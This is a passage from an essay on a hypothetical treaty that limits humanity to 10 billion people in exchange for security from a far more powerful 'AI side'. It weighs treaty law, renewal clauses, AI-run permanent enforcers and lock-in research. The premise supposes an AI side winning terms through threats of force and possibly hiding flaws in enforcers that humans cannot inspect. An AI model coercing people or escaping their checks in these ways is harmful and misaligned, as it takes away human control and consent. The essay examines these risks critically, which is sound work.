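The International Law Commission considered whether a state that had escaped the threat might choose to keep the treaty. It decided that the treaty must still count as void from the beginning, so that the state could make its choice "in a position of full legal equality". If the state kept the terms, it would in effect be making a new treaty.

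Suppose the signers of 2030 accepted the limit under threat of force, and people in 2090, after sixty safe years, are glad they did. Their gladness and long acceptance would not make the original agreement valid. Under article 45 of the convention, a state that knows the facts and goes along with a treaty can lose the right to object to it on several grounds, such as error or fraud, but not on the ground that it was forced to agree. This rule is sensible for the reason Hume gave in his example of the usurper.

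Winning the argument would also release the AI side from its promises, as a clean slate would. Winning would therefore help the couple only if the AI side had become gentler or weaker since it threatened their grandparents.

Innocent people might also come to rely on the limit. By 2300 the AI side could consist of minds that had threatened no one, kept every promise and planned their lives around a human population of 10 billion. They would have a fair claim to notice and gradual change. It is less clear that their reliance could oblige humans to keep a promise that an earlier generation was forced to make.

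### Iceland's fish

The International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973) shows what happens when a small country argues that it was forced into an agreement and that conditions have since changed. In 1958 Iceland claimed the exclusive right to fish within 12 miles of its coast, and the Royal Navy opposed the claim by force. The two countries settled in 1961. Britain accepted the 12-mile limit, but its boats could keep fishing in parts of the outer six miles for three years. In return, Iceland promised six months' notice of any further extension and agreed that either country could take a dispute about it to the court. In 1971 Iceland announced a further extension, which became a 50-mile limit, and Britain took the dispute to the court.

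Iceland refused to appear, though it sent letters giving its reasons. The judges had to decide only whether the promise to accept the court's jurisdiction still held, and they found by 14 votes to one that it did.

One of the letters mentioned the Royal Navy. The judges agreed that a treaty made under a threat of force is void, but they would not consider so serious a charge when it was vague and without evidence. They relied on records, drawn up and supplied by Britain, that seemed to show free negotiation between equals. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice, in a separate opinion, found it hard to take seriously a complaint of duress from the country that had received all the immediate concessions. Judge Luis Padilla Nervo, the lone dissenter, thought the mere presence of a great power's navy could be enough pressure on a small country.

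Later humans would face similar difficulties. The AI side would probably have the fullest record of the negotiations, and it could describe humans as Fitzmaurice described Iceland. The signers would have received wealth and security from the first day, and the limit would not have restricted anyone for three decades. Padilla Nervo's argument would suit later humans better, since far more capable machines might not need to make explicit threats. But if superior strength alone made a treaty void, a weak party could never make a valid treaty with a strong one, and humans could not secure any binding promise from the AI side.

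Iceland also argued that conditions had changed. By 1971 many countries, including Britain, claimed 12 miles, so Iceland seemed to have made a concession for something it could now have had without one. The International Court of Justice answered that Iceland had already taken the benefits and had to perform its side of the bargain. Fitzmaurice compared Iceland to a man who buys something and then finds that prices have fallen, which doesn't entitle him to a refund.

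Iceland also complained that the catching power of modern fleets endangered its vital interests. The judges said that a change of circumstances counts only if it makes the remaining obligations "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". Iceland had promised to let the court settle disputes about wider fishing limits, and this was such a dispute.

The judgment is a narrow precedent because it concerned a promise to go to court. The judges left open whether better trawlers might affect the fishing rights themselves. The character of a promise to limit population could change much more than that of a promise to go to court. Iceland also got its 200-mile zone in 1976, after more clashes at sea, because Britain was not prepared to go to war over cod. Later humans could not count on the AI side to be so restrained.

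### What would count as a fundamental change

The rule that Iceland relied on is now article 62 of the Vienna Convention. It lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, a narrow ground for ending a treaty when the conditions it rested on have changed radically. The International Law Commission sets out five conditions, all of which a state must meet:

- the circumstances that changed existed when the parties made the treaty;
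- the change is fundamental;
- the parties did not foresee it;
- their consent rested essentially on the old circumstances;
- the change radically transforms what a party still has to do.

The commission noted that national courts had often recognised the principle but had always found some reason not to apply it. It kept the rule anyway, because a party stuck with outdated and burdensome terms that the other party refuses to discuss may eventually act outside the law. The commission also made this a general rule based on fairness rather than an unspoken term of each treaty. The rule could therefore apply, by analogy, to the model agreement, even though the signers provided no way to leave.

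| Change after 2030 | Unforeseen? | Did consent rest on its absence? | Does it transform what humans must do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live far longer | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Humans gain access to new territory in space | No | No | No |
| The AI side no longer poses a danger | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Research shows that digital minds feel nothing | Doubtful | Perhaps | No |

A sudden, large increase in lifespans is the best candidate for a change that would justify leaving or reopening the agreement, because keeping to the limit would then stop births for centuries. Enforcing that would surely be essentially different from what the signers agreed to.

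A later generation may be unable to rely on changed circumstances if the signers foresaw the change. Fitzmaurice wrote that the doctrine concerns changes the parties never contemplated, and Bostrom and Shulman had already listed extreme longevity among the things AI might bring. When Hungary also pleaded changed circumstances in the Danube case, the judges said that new environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. So the more carefully the signers thought about the future, the weaker their descendants' claim would be, unless the signers also wrote what they foresaw into the agreement. If they discussed longevity but left the number fixed, their descendants would have a weaker claim than if they had never thought of it.

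New territory does nothing for the claim. If humans could settle a thousand more planets within their share, they might find the limit absurd, but they would have to do exactly what they had done before. (It would be different if the parties had chosen 10 billion because the Earth could not feed more.)

The disappearance of the danger is more troubling. Fair play, the natural duty of justice and the appeal to survival all give people reason to keep to the limit only while it protects them. Release under Article 62 depends instead on whether the burden has changed, and a limit of 10 billion is the same burden after the danger has gone. This is the couple's strongest moral reason to be released, but treaty law handles it badly.

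English contract law is more lenient in such cases. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), Henry had rented rooms overlooking the route of Edward VII's coronation procession, which was postponed when the king fell ill. He could still have used the rooms as agreed, but the court released him from paying the balance because the purpose of the contract was to let him watch the procession. Couples who went without a third child to prevent a war that could no longer happen would be in much the same position. One difference is that the agreement would have protected the couples' grandparents for a time, whereas Henry never got what he had rented the rooms for.

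If the AI side withdrew the security it had promised, humans would have a better argument than changed circumstances. Under the International Law Commission's rule on breach, which became article 60, a party may end or suspend a two-party treaty, in whole or in part, when the other violates a provision essential to its purpose. Humans could then raise the limit. But the rule protects the AI side too. If some governments miscounted and the population reached 10,000,050,000, the AI side might claim that humans had broken the essential term and that its guarantee was at an end. The commission limited the rule to serious breaches because states had often used trivial ones as pretexts, but the AI side could decide for itself whether a breach was serious.

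### Two ways to lose the claim

Article 62 does not apply to treaties that establish a boundary, because the commission thought that reopening borders would cause dangerous friction. If the division of resources counts as a boundary, later humans could not cite longer lives as a reason to claim more than 0.01% of the resources. To reopen the population limit, they would have to argue that it is separable from the division.

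France made an argument like this before the Permanent Court of International Justice in the *Free Zones* case, decided in 1932. Treaties of 1815 and 1816 had created zones in France, near Geneva, outside the French customs barrier. France said that those treaties had lapsed, and it distinguished territorial rights from "personal" rights that states create when they make a territorial settlement. The population limit fits the description of personal rights very well, but the court decided against France without ruling on the distinction. In an earlier case between Bremen and Prussia, a German court had refused to release a party from only the restrictive clauses of an exchange of territory. Humans who wanted to keep the 0.01% and drop the limit would be asking for much the same thing.

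The court in *Free Zones* also accepted Switzerland's argument that France had waited too long after the changes became apparent. Unlike the complaint about force, a complaint about changed circumstances can lapse if people live with the change for years without objecting. So if a treatment for ageing arrived in 2061, governments would have to raise the matter soon afterwards, while the people it affected most were still young or unborn.

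A successful claim of fundamental change of circumstances would not automatically end or alter the agreement. Britain argued in the *Fisheries* case that the doctrine only entitles a party to ask for termination and, if the other party disagrees, to take the dispute to a body with the power to decide. The International Law Commission hoped the doctrine would press parties to compromise, but it would put no pressure on an AI side that could simply refuse, with no judge to rule on the claim. Later humans would be much better off with a way out written into the agreement.

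### Ending on a date

Most treaties have a clause on when they end or how a party may leave. When the International Law Commission surveyed these clauses in 1966, it found that treaties usually ran for one to twelve years, though some ran for 50 or even 99. Many continued indefinitely after an initial period of five or ten years, but allowed either party to leave on six or twelve months' notice. The model agreement is very unusual by these standards.

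Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who has written a report on agreements made before advanced AI, says such agreements need some flexibility. The people drafting them do not know which future will happen, or even all the possibilities, and the world that results may be quite unfamiliar to them. He gives the mild example of a shopkeeper who rents a neon sign for years and then finds it useless because a war brings restrictions on lighting at night. He proposes that the parties agree now to be bound by certain decisions that people will make later, when they know more, within limits the parties set in advance.

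An expiry date is the simplest way to leave the decision to later people. Jefferson's 19-year term would be too short to interest the AI side, but an end date of 2130 would give that side a century of restraint, including about seventy years in which the limit might restrict births.

The philosopher William MacAskill recommends temporary terms for any international project to build superintelligence. He proposes reauthorization clauses, under which an institution ends unless its members approve it again. These are partly meant to prevent lock-in, the point after which some feature of the world is very unlikely to change for a very long time. His model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders started with interim agreements in 1964, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. MacAskill says the temporary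 terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The interim agreements gave the American partner most of the votes, and it lost that majority under the permanent ones.

An end date helps the side that expects to be stronger when the agreement expires. Intelsat's other members could expect their position to improve with time, because they were acquiring the technology that the United States already had. Humans would probably be in the opposite position. If the AI side grew more powerful each decade and the agreement expired in 2130, humans would have to renegotiate when their bargaining position was weakest.

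The parties could instead let the population limit expire and keep the guarantee of security permanent. The AI side would then lose its assurance after 2130, and it might ask for something in return, such as a smaller human share. But if it expected to be unassailable by then, it would give up little by agreeing, because human numbers would hardly matter to it.

### Renewing every generation

The parties to an agreement can use a renewal clause to extend it indefinitely, so that it no longer comes up for renewal. This happened with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty came into force in 1970 and required the parties to meet after 25 years and decide, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. The countries without nuclear weapons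 thereby gave up their best chance to press the nuclear powers to disarm. They received a stronger system of reviews in return, but the reviews of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document.

A similar clause in the model agreement would bring the decision forward to 2055, six years before the limit was due to restrict anyone. If everyone lived to 80 and the number of births were constant, about 60% of adults in 2055 would have been adults at the signing, and only about 11% would have been born after it. The signers could therefore make the limit permanent before it restricted any of them. At a second review, in 2080, people born after the signing would be just over half of the adults. A fair clause would therefore have to forbid indefinite extension. That would bind later people too, but only to preserve their successors' ability to choose.

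The clause must also specify what happens if the two sides disagree. If the limit ends unless both renew it, humans could drop it by doing nothing, and the AI side would face a crisis every 25 years. If it continues unless both agree to end it, the review would have little effect, and people could be left waiting for a change, as the Anishinaabe were for the Crown to raise their annuity. As a compromise, the limit could continue unless a majority of adults voted against it in two consecutive reviews. This would give the AI side 25 years' warning and prevent a single reckless generation from ending the agreement.

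Letting a later generation leave or reopen the agreement is fairly safe because population changes slowly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and it tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. By contrast, if humans abandoned their limit and grew by 1% a year, they would need almost ten years to go from 10 billion to 11 billion and about 70 years to reach 20 billion. The AI side could see this happening and would have decades to respond. The risk of renewal is more political than military, because every review would invite people on both sides to campaign on fear of the other.

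### Letting humans change the number within bounds

A different design would let humans raise the limit without the AI side's consent, but only by a fixed amount. If they could raise it by a tenth every 25 years, a limit of 10 billion could reach 14.6 billion after a century and 21.4 billion after two. At that maximum, the average human portion after 200 years would be a little under half of the original. The AI side would lose very little assurance, because it could calculate the maximum for any year. The design would not help the young people affected by a sudden rise in lifespans, who would need a separate exception.

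The AI side might ask for a matching power to cut the human share by a tenth every 25 years. Humans should refuse, and they could justify this by a rule that each side may change a term only when it bears the burden itself. That rule would let humans raise the limit, which mainly reduces their own portions, but would not let the AI side cut the human share, which would take from humans. The AI side could object that a larger human population might be more dangerous to it, which is why the bounds on increases are needed.

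One of the legal tools in O'Keefe's report is the option, an offer that the person who made it may not withdraw. The AI side could grant humans an option to lift the limit at any time by reducing their share from 0.01% to 0.001%. The signers would not have to guess whether their descendants would prefer a larger population to greater wealth, and the AI side would receive the share that humans gave up. But a generation that used the option would forfeit nine-tenths of its successors' inheritance, so one majority vote should probably not be enough to do so.

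O'Keefe also considers replacing exact terms with standards that someone applies later. Instead of 10 billion, the agreement could allow as many humans as could live decently without seeking more than 0.01%. This would follow the purpose of the limit much more closely than a number would. A reader of the report worried that flexible terms could make matters worse if one party became far more powerful than the other, since it would then be valuable to hold that party to its earlier promises. O'Keefe accepted that a powerful party might exploit flexibility and that in some cases the risk would be too great. Humans should therefore want the guarantee of security in the plainest terms possible and vaguer language for their own obligations, although the AI side would have the same reason to want the opposite.

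### Leaving with a share

A right to leave would free people whom a majority had outvoted. If humans hold 0.01% of all available resources and number 10 billion, the agreed limit, each person's equal share is ten quadrillionths of the total. Anyone could take that share, give up the AI side's protection and any claim to more, and live outside the limit. The limit for everyone else would fall by one for each person who left, so that those who stayed could not replace them.

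Letting people leave with a portion of the universe would answer the complaint that nobody can decline the inheritance, and it would make staying better evidence of consent. It would give the AI side less assurance than the other designs, because it would create human groups with no limit on their numbers and no treaty to lose. Those who left would be taking a risk, since their portion would be worth little without security. Many would presumably stay for that reason, and their staying would then be weak evidence of consent.

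The leavers' descendants would not have promised anything either. If a group that left grew by 1% a year, in about 230 years its average portion would fall from ten quadrillionths to one quadrillionth, the minimum that Bostrom and Shulman suggest for each person. Its members could then make the same argument as the couple in 2090, that the leavers had no right to give up the claims of people not yet born.

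## What changes if AI enforces the agreement without end?

Until now, every long-lived rule has needed living people to carry it out. Soldiers, judges and clerks die, change their minds or lose power to somebody stronger, and the rule weakens as a result. AI could do their work without these weaknesses, so a population limit might stay in force for thousands of years after the last human who supported it has died.

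### How past enforcers failed

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, published *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in 2023. The paper lists what has made governments unstable. Foreign armies invade, as they did to end Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. New technology spreads new values, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Rebels succeed, sometimes because the army lets them. Leaders die, and their successors want something else.

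A ruler's death may matter less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues mention a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. The economist Bryan Caplan, however, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. If Sandberg is right, even an immortal enforcer would need its helpers to stay loyal to keep the agreement in force.

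### Building an enforcer that lasts

William MacAskill describes how to do this for a constitution in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and he says two countries could do much the same for a treaty. Applied to the model agreement, the steps would be:

1. The parties train an AI system to understand the agreement and give it the goal of enforcing it.
2. They build the police and military machines on both sides to obey the agreement, to stop anyone from making machines that don't, and to refer unclear cases to the enforcing system.
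3. They store copies of the system in many places, so that nobody can destroy it by destroying one of them.
4. They reload the original from time to time and have it check that the working copies, which learn and change, still have the original goal.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them directly about the American constitution.

Preserving the data is the easy part of enforcing the agreement forever. If a system keeps many copies, the chance that random damage alters most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

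Keeping the AI enforcer's goal the same is harder, because the enforcer has to learn about the world, and learning might change that goal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution start several fresh copies for an important decision, give each a different summary of the facts, and let them discuss it. Less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones, and the institution could often reset its systems to a tested state. If some argument kept changing the copies' views, an institution determined never to change could keep them from encountering it, or stop philosophical inquiry altogether.

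Even a numerical limit, such as 10 billion people, requires somebody to decide who counts as a living human. By the year 3000 there might be people with half their minds in a machine, or people whose genes had changed so much that they could no longer have children with anybody else. A copy of the AI from 2030 would judge them by the ideas of 2030. To avoid such cases, it might forbid the technology that produced them, and the population limit would then restrict medicine too.

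The parties would also have to specify in the agreement what happens after a breach. If the population reached 10,000,000,001, an enforcer that took the words literally could restore the limit immediately only by killing someone. A human court would not order that. An AI system that understood the agreement's purpose might not kill anyone either, and Finnveden and colleagues expect that designers could discuss a wide variety of such cases with it beforehand.

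Many revolutions have succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on the crowd, but machines built to obey the agreement would not refuse. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one AI system to watch each person. They estimate that hardware at least roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 10 billion people all year would cost about $880 trillion, around eight times what the world produces in a year. But computing has become between six and 300 times cheaper every decade, and they think preventing a rebellion would take much less surveillance anyway. Enforcing a population limit might take more, since the enforcers would have to know about pregnancies as well as weapons.

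### How sure they are

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in when its long-run outcome was once notably uncertain and is now much less so. They avoid defining lock-in as being almost impossible to change, because that depends on who is trying to make the change. Under the model agreement, the AI side could agree to a higher limit on any day, so the limit would never be impossible to change. It would still be locked in if the AI side could be relied on never to want a change.

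They make claims about what is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and people willing to invest heavily in stability. They are fairly sure that a dominant institution could preserve its goals as information and defend itself. They are less sure that anybody could give AI the right goals and keep those goals from drifting, partly because nobody yet knows how to do the first. They are especially confident that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could avoid most causes of change by stagnating. Leaving aside an encounter with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

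MacAskill is not confident that such institutions will arise, but he thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have equally permanent effects. He also points out that these institutions could start small, since a government that can secure its power for 10 years may use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. Ten such terms, each twice as long as the last, would total 10,230 years. An expiry date on the population limit therefore protects later humans only if nobody can use the first term to secure a second.

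These arguments only partly apply to the model agreement. Finnveden and colleagues mostly imagine one dominant institution whose systems test each other, and they rely on the testers being at least as competent as the system they test. Humans dealing with a far more capable AI side would not meet that condition. The AI side could check the enforcer for hidden flaws, while humans might have to trust what the AI side reported.

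Bostrom and Shulman consider this problem for treaty bots. Two parties who distrust each other could build the machine together, but this fails if one of them cannot detect a weakness that the other has planted. Alternatively, the less sophisticated party could design the machine and the more sophisticated one could inspect it. Under the second arrangement, humans would have to design an enforcer that could hold the AI side to its promises, and it is doubtful that they could do this without help from any machine that they could not check themselves.

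Bostrom and Shulman, who offer all their propositions very tentatively, give reasons both for and against permanence. They think people will need an extremely stable peace, because if wars and revolutions came as often as usual in a society running at digital speed, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. But they also warn against "making too many specific permanent choices early", especially choices that could remove the will to reverse them. They seem to want the guarantee of human security to last, but a maximum of 10 billion people would be a very specific choice made very early.

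### Losing the power to refuse

Hume wrote in another of his essays that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. If he is right, any old law still in force must have had some support among the living, or at least among enough of the people who carried it out. This support was a poor substitute for consent, but it meant that past generations could never enforce their laws by themselves. Jefferson called enforcing an expired law an act of force, and that force had to come from living people, who could withhold it.

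The dead-hand objection has always been a little less serious in practice than in theory, because people could let a hated law fall into disuse without repealing it, and officials could be lenient. Under China's one-child policy, some local officials forced women to have abortions, while others accepted a fine or left births off the books. AI that enforced the limit perfectly might prevent such abuses, but it would also end the leniency. And if no human could stop the AI, the limit would stay in force whether or not later generations accepted it, so nobody could tell the couple in 2090 that it depended on their own generation's acceptance.

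However, humans could keep the power to decide even if AI enforced the agreement. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting. An enforcer could then protect a review every 25 years as reliably as the limit itself. For 149 years, the Crown ignored a clause that let the Anishinaabe's annuity rise, which an independent enforcer with power over both parties would not have allowed.

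Stronger enforcement makes good terms better and bad terms worse. Since humans would be much the weaker party, they might want a strong enforcer for the guarantee of security more than the AI side would. But they should refuse an enforcer that also makes the AI side's veto permanent.

### When only one signatory dies

Unless human lives become much longer, everybody who signed for humanity in 2030 would be dead by 2150, while the AI signatory might not have changed at all. MacAskill notes that digital minds do not age and that their values could stay exactly the same for millions of years.

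The AI signatory has a better claim in one respect because it survives. It could tell the couple's great-grandchildren that it had made a promise itself, had kept it for two centuries at some sacrifice, and expected the same in return. An heir of the Genoese bankers could not say that. But Jefferson's answer would still apply, because the signers could not give away rights that were never theirs, no matter how long the other party survived.

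An AI's survival weakens its claim in another respect. If the AI side obtained the limit by threats, the AI that made those threats could not claim to have relied on the limit in good faith, as newer AIs could.

The AI's survival also gives it an advantage in disputes about what the agreement means. The AI side could reload the mind that negotiated the agreement and ask it what a clause meant, but no living human would remember. Humans could store simulations of their own negotiators' brains, if the technology existed. Later people might find these simulations useful as witnesses, but would have no reason to accept them as judges, because that would give the dead authority over the living.

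A party that does not die can also wait. Suppose that the agreement came up for renewal every 25 years and that at each review there was a 5% chance of humans agreeing to make it permanent, perhaps because a recent scare had frightened them. Over 20 reviews, or 500 years, the chance that they would do so at least once is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

Humans would have to refuse a permanent extension every time the AI side sought one, because agreeing once would be enough to make the limit permanent. Finnveden and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that societies will probably stabilise some of their features eventually. A ban on permanent extension would keep the limit from becoming permanent this way, if the AI enforced the ban too.

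Under the model agreement, humans can raise the limit only by persuading the AI side to consent. That might work over the centuries if AI minds changed as human societies do. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances because older scientists die, not because they change their minds, and suggests that moral progress may work similarly. If so, an AI side still made up of the minds that signed in 2030 would be especially hard to persuade.

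### Children designed to approve

People could also make the limit last without surveillance by creating descendants who would never want to change it. MacAskill expects that, with advanced enough technology, parents or governments could choose the preferences of biological children as well as those of machines. He thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because somebody would have designed them to.

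Suppose the signers arranged for later humans to approve of the limit. An official in 2090 could then report that 99% of adults supported it. Would their approval do anything to justify the limit?

Whether designing people to accept the limit would remove its burden depends on what the designers changed. If they made people want fewer children, the limit would hardly restrict anybody, and much of the burden would be gone. If they left the desire for children alone and added only a belief that the limit was right, a couple refused a permit would grieve as much as anyone else while thinking the official had done the right thing. The burden would remain, although the couple wouldn't complain. Bostrom and Shulman say that people should try not to create miserable minds, even minds that would be glad to have been made, and the same seems true of designing a couple to accept a lasting grief.

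Approval is also weaker evidence that the limit is acceptable when nobody could have withheld it. A woman's support is some evidence that the terms are acceptable if she has heard the case against the limit and could have been convinced by it. Her support is not evidence of this if her designers made sure that no argument could convince her. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that informed consent does not reliably protect AI workers when somebody has engineered that consent.

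The obvious reply is that all parents shape their children. A child raised in a small religious community may find it very hard to doubt what her parents taught her, and we don't usually dismiss her adult beliefs for that reason. I think this reply is right, so the line between education and design is not sharp. But education fails often enough that some children of believers become sceptics and argue with the rest. If design never failed, nobody would be left to notice that the danger had passed. Bostrom and Shulman warn against this kind of choice, since it removes the will to reverse it.

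If nobody wanted to reopen the limit, nobody would feel wronged by it, even if it were cruel. The signers therefore could not cite their descendants' contentment as proof that they had chosen well.

### Signing before anyone knows who would win

In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse makes a case for binding agreements early, while the future is still uncertain. He compares this to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Similarly, two great powers that each fear losing everything to the other in a race for advanced AI can both gain by agreeing to share, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to agree.

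He illustrates this with a model of the United States and China. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Each country values resources by their order of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A country with a chance p of winning should then accept any guaranteed amount above

10^(4p) units.

At even odds this is only 100 units, so both parties do far better with an equal split of 5,000 each than by racing. Moorhouse also shows that the joint gain from a deal can be expected to shrink as the odds become clearer, so the parties do best to sign as early as they can.

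If the two parties are humans and the AI side instead, the same formula gives the smallest share that humans should accept:

| Humans' chance of winning without a deal | Smallest share worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.025% |
| 25% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |

The 0.01% in the model agreement happens to equal what the loser keeps anyway in Moorhouse's example. Humans with any chance of winning should therefore ask for more, or for the same share without a population limit. If losing meant extinction, they might reasonably accept less. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the signers' bargaining power could be greatest before they understood what they were bargaining over.

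The signers' best excuse would be that they had to decide for people not yet born, because by the time those people could speak for themselves, the AI side would have had no reason to listen.

But Moorhouse bases his general case on the idea that everyone who makes such a deal improves their own prospects and "nobody else is hurt". This is plausible when two adults bet their own future wealth. It is less plausible for the great powers, since an equal division of the stars would also bind Americans and Chinese born centuries later. Those people could still live as they liked within their half, whereas the signers of the model agreement would promise that other people would go without children.

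Moorhouse himself notes that societies forbid children to marry, take on debt or sign long contracts, because children may not appreciate what they are giving up. Under the population limit, adults would give up on children's behalf something the children could not lawfully give up themselves.

The signers could answer that later people are not hurt if the alternative was a lost war. This may be right for the period of danger, but it does not cover a permanent veto that the AI side would have signed without. So the claim might be true of only part of the agreement, and the signers could not use that part to defend the whole.

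Moorhouse proposes several safeguards against unwise deals, though he doesn't think any of them is watertight. Some protect people born later much more than others.

- **Tests of understanding.** Only people who understood the stakes could make a deal. The signers might pass easily, but this would do nothing for people who were not there to take the test.
- **Voiding.** A judge, possibly an AI model that both sides had agreed on, could cancel a deal if someone had seriously misjudged it given what they could have known. This would help if the signers had exaggerated the danger. It would not help if they had judged well and the danger had since passed.
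- **Caps.** Nobody could stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The equivalent for a population limit would be a cap on the number of years to which the signers could commit other people.
- **Limits on subject matter.** Early deals could settle who owns what, without settling how the owners use it. The division of resources would pass this test. The population limit would fail it, because it governs how humans live within their own share.
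- **Stages.** A first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years. Moorhouse's precedent is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its parties did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth.

Limiting what the agreement covers would help later humans most, because it would keep the guarantee and the division but leave out the clause that people born later would have most reason to resent. Making the agreement in stages would also help, but as with any renewal clause, the side that had grown stronger would dictate the next terms.

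### One great peace or many small bargains

The lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein doubt that a single agreement to keep the peace could hold. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they model a contest in which humans and AI systems can each attack or leave the other alone. If both keep the peace, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

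A contract not to fight would not change this, because the loser could not sue. After a successful attack there might be no courts left, and perhaps no humans. Salib and Goldstein therefore call such an agreement unenforceable. Their objection concerns ordinary law. It would not obviously apply to a treaty bot strong enough to restrain both sides, but it would apply if humans had to rely on the AI side to restrain itself.

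"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that humans and AI could make many small bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce each one. In the paper's model, each side gains 3 from every bargain, so after 1,667 bargains it has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack. Both sides then do better by keeping the peace, even though neither has promised to.

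The result holds only if the bargaining has no known final round and both sides value the future highly. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack then, and so to attack before the other did. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally only increase the number of trades needed, but if each trade were worth even 0.06% less than the one before, their total value would never exceed 5,000.

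One could try to rebuild the population limit from bargains like these. Every year, with no final year set, humans would promise to stay below 10 billion for the next year, and the AI side would give them medicine or energy in return. If people in 2090 renewed the bargain, the promise would be their own.

The AI side could not offer security itself in exchange for the limit. A year without medicine from the AI side would be unpleasant, but people might not survive a year without security, and a bargain they renew under that threat is no freer than the original. Peace would have to come from the value of all the trade between the two sides, as it does in the model.

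That creates another difficulty, because the trade must keep its value to the AI side. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail if humans had nothing left to offer. They think human labour could keep some value even after AI became better at every task, because AI might gain by concentrating on what it did best and leaving the rest to humans. Since the AI side would already hold 99.99% of resources, labour would probably be most of what humans had to sell.

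In a yearly bargain, humans could always agree to limit their numbers, but what the AI side offered in return would depend on how much it worried about human growth. When it stopped worrying, it would stop offering anything, and the limit would lapse. The bargain would thus release humans once the danger had passed, which treaty law does badly. However, humans would have a motive to seem dangerous, since they could ask for more by threatening to increase their population.

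A majority could still sell the freedom of a minority who wanted large families. To avoid this, the AI side could pay individual couples to have fewer children. If it set aside another 0.0001% of resources, a hundredth of the human share, to prevent the 300 million lives by which the population would exceed the limit at its projected peak, the payment for each birth forgone would be 3.3 quadrillionths of resources. That is a third of what each person would get if the human share were divided equally. Couples who wanted another child more than the payment could refuse.

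But the AI side would not know which couples had been planning another child, and people who had never wanted one would also take the money. If it had to pay all 10 billion people, the same sum would make each only 1% richer, which would persuade very few. The price would also rise steeply if people began to live for centuries. And some families would refuse any payment, so the population could eventually pass 10 billion.

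Short, renewable agreements could keep the population near a limit for as long as both sides gained from them, with the consent of the people who bore the burden, but they could not guarantee a permanent maximum. The AI side might accept this, because human numbers change slowly enough for it to foresee a failed renewal and offer better terms.
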